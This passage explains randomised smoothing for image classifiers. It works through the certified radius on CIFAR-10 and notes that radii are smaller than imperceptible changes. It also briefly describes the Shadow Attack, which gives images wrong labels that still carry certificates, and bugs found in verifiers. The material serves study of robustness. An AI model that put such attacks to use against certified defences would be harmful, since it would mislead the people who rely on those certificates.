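can alter the outcome. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, far outside that radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agreed, they would establish only that p is at least 0.99993, at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.95. More noise would extend the radius but make the picture harder to classify.

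*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that randomised smoothing takes substantial extra computation, and that its certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see.

A certificate guarantees only that an image's label stays the same within a certain radius, not that the label is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack as having broken certified defences. The attack makes changes that are hard to notice but larger than the certified radius, producing an image with the wrong label and its own certificate. The mathematics still holds, because the guarantee does not cover changes that large. The software that checks such proofs can also be wrong. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.
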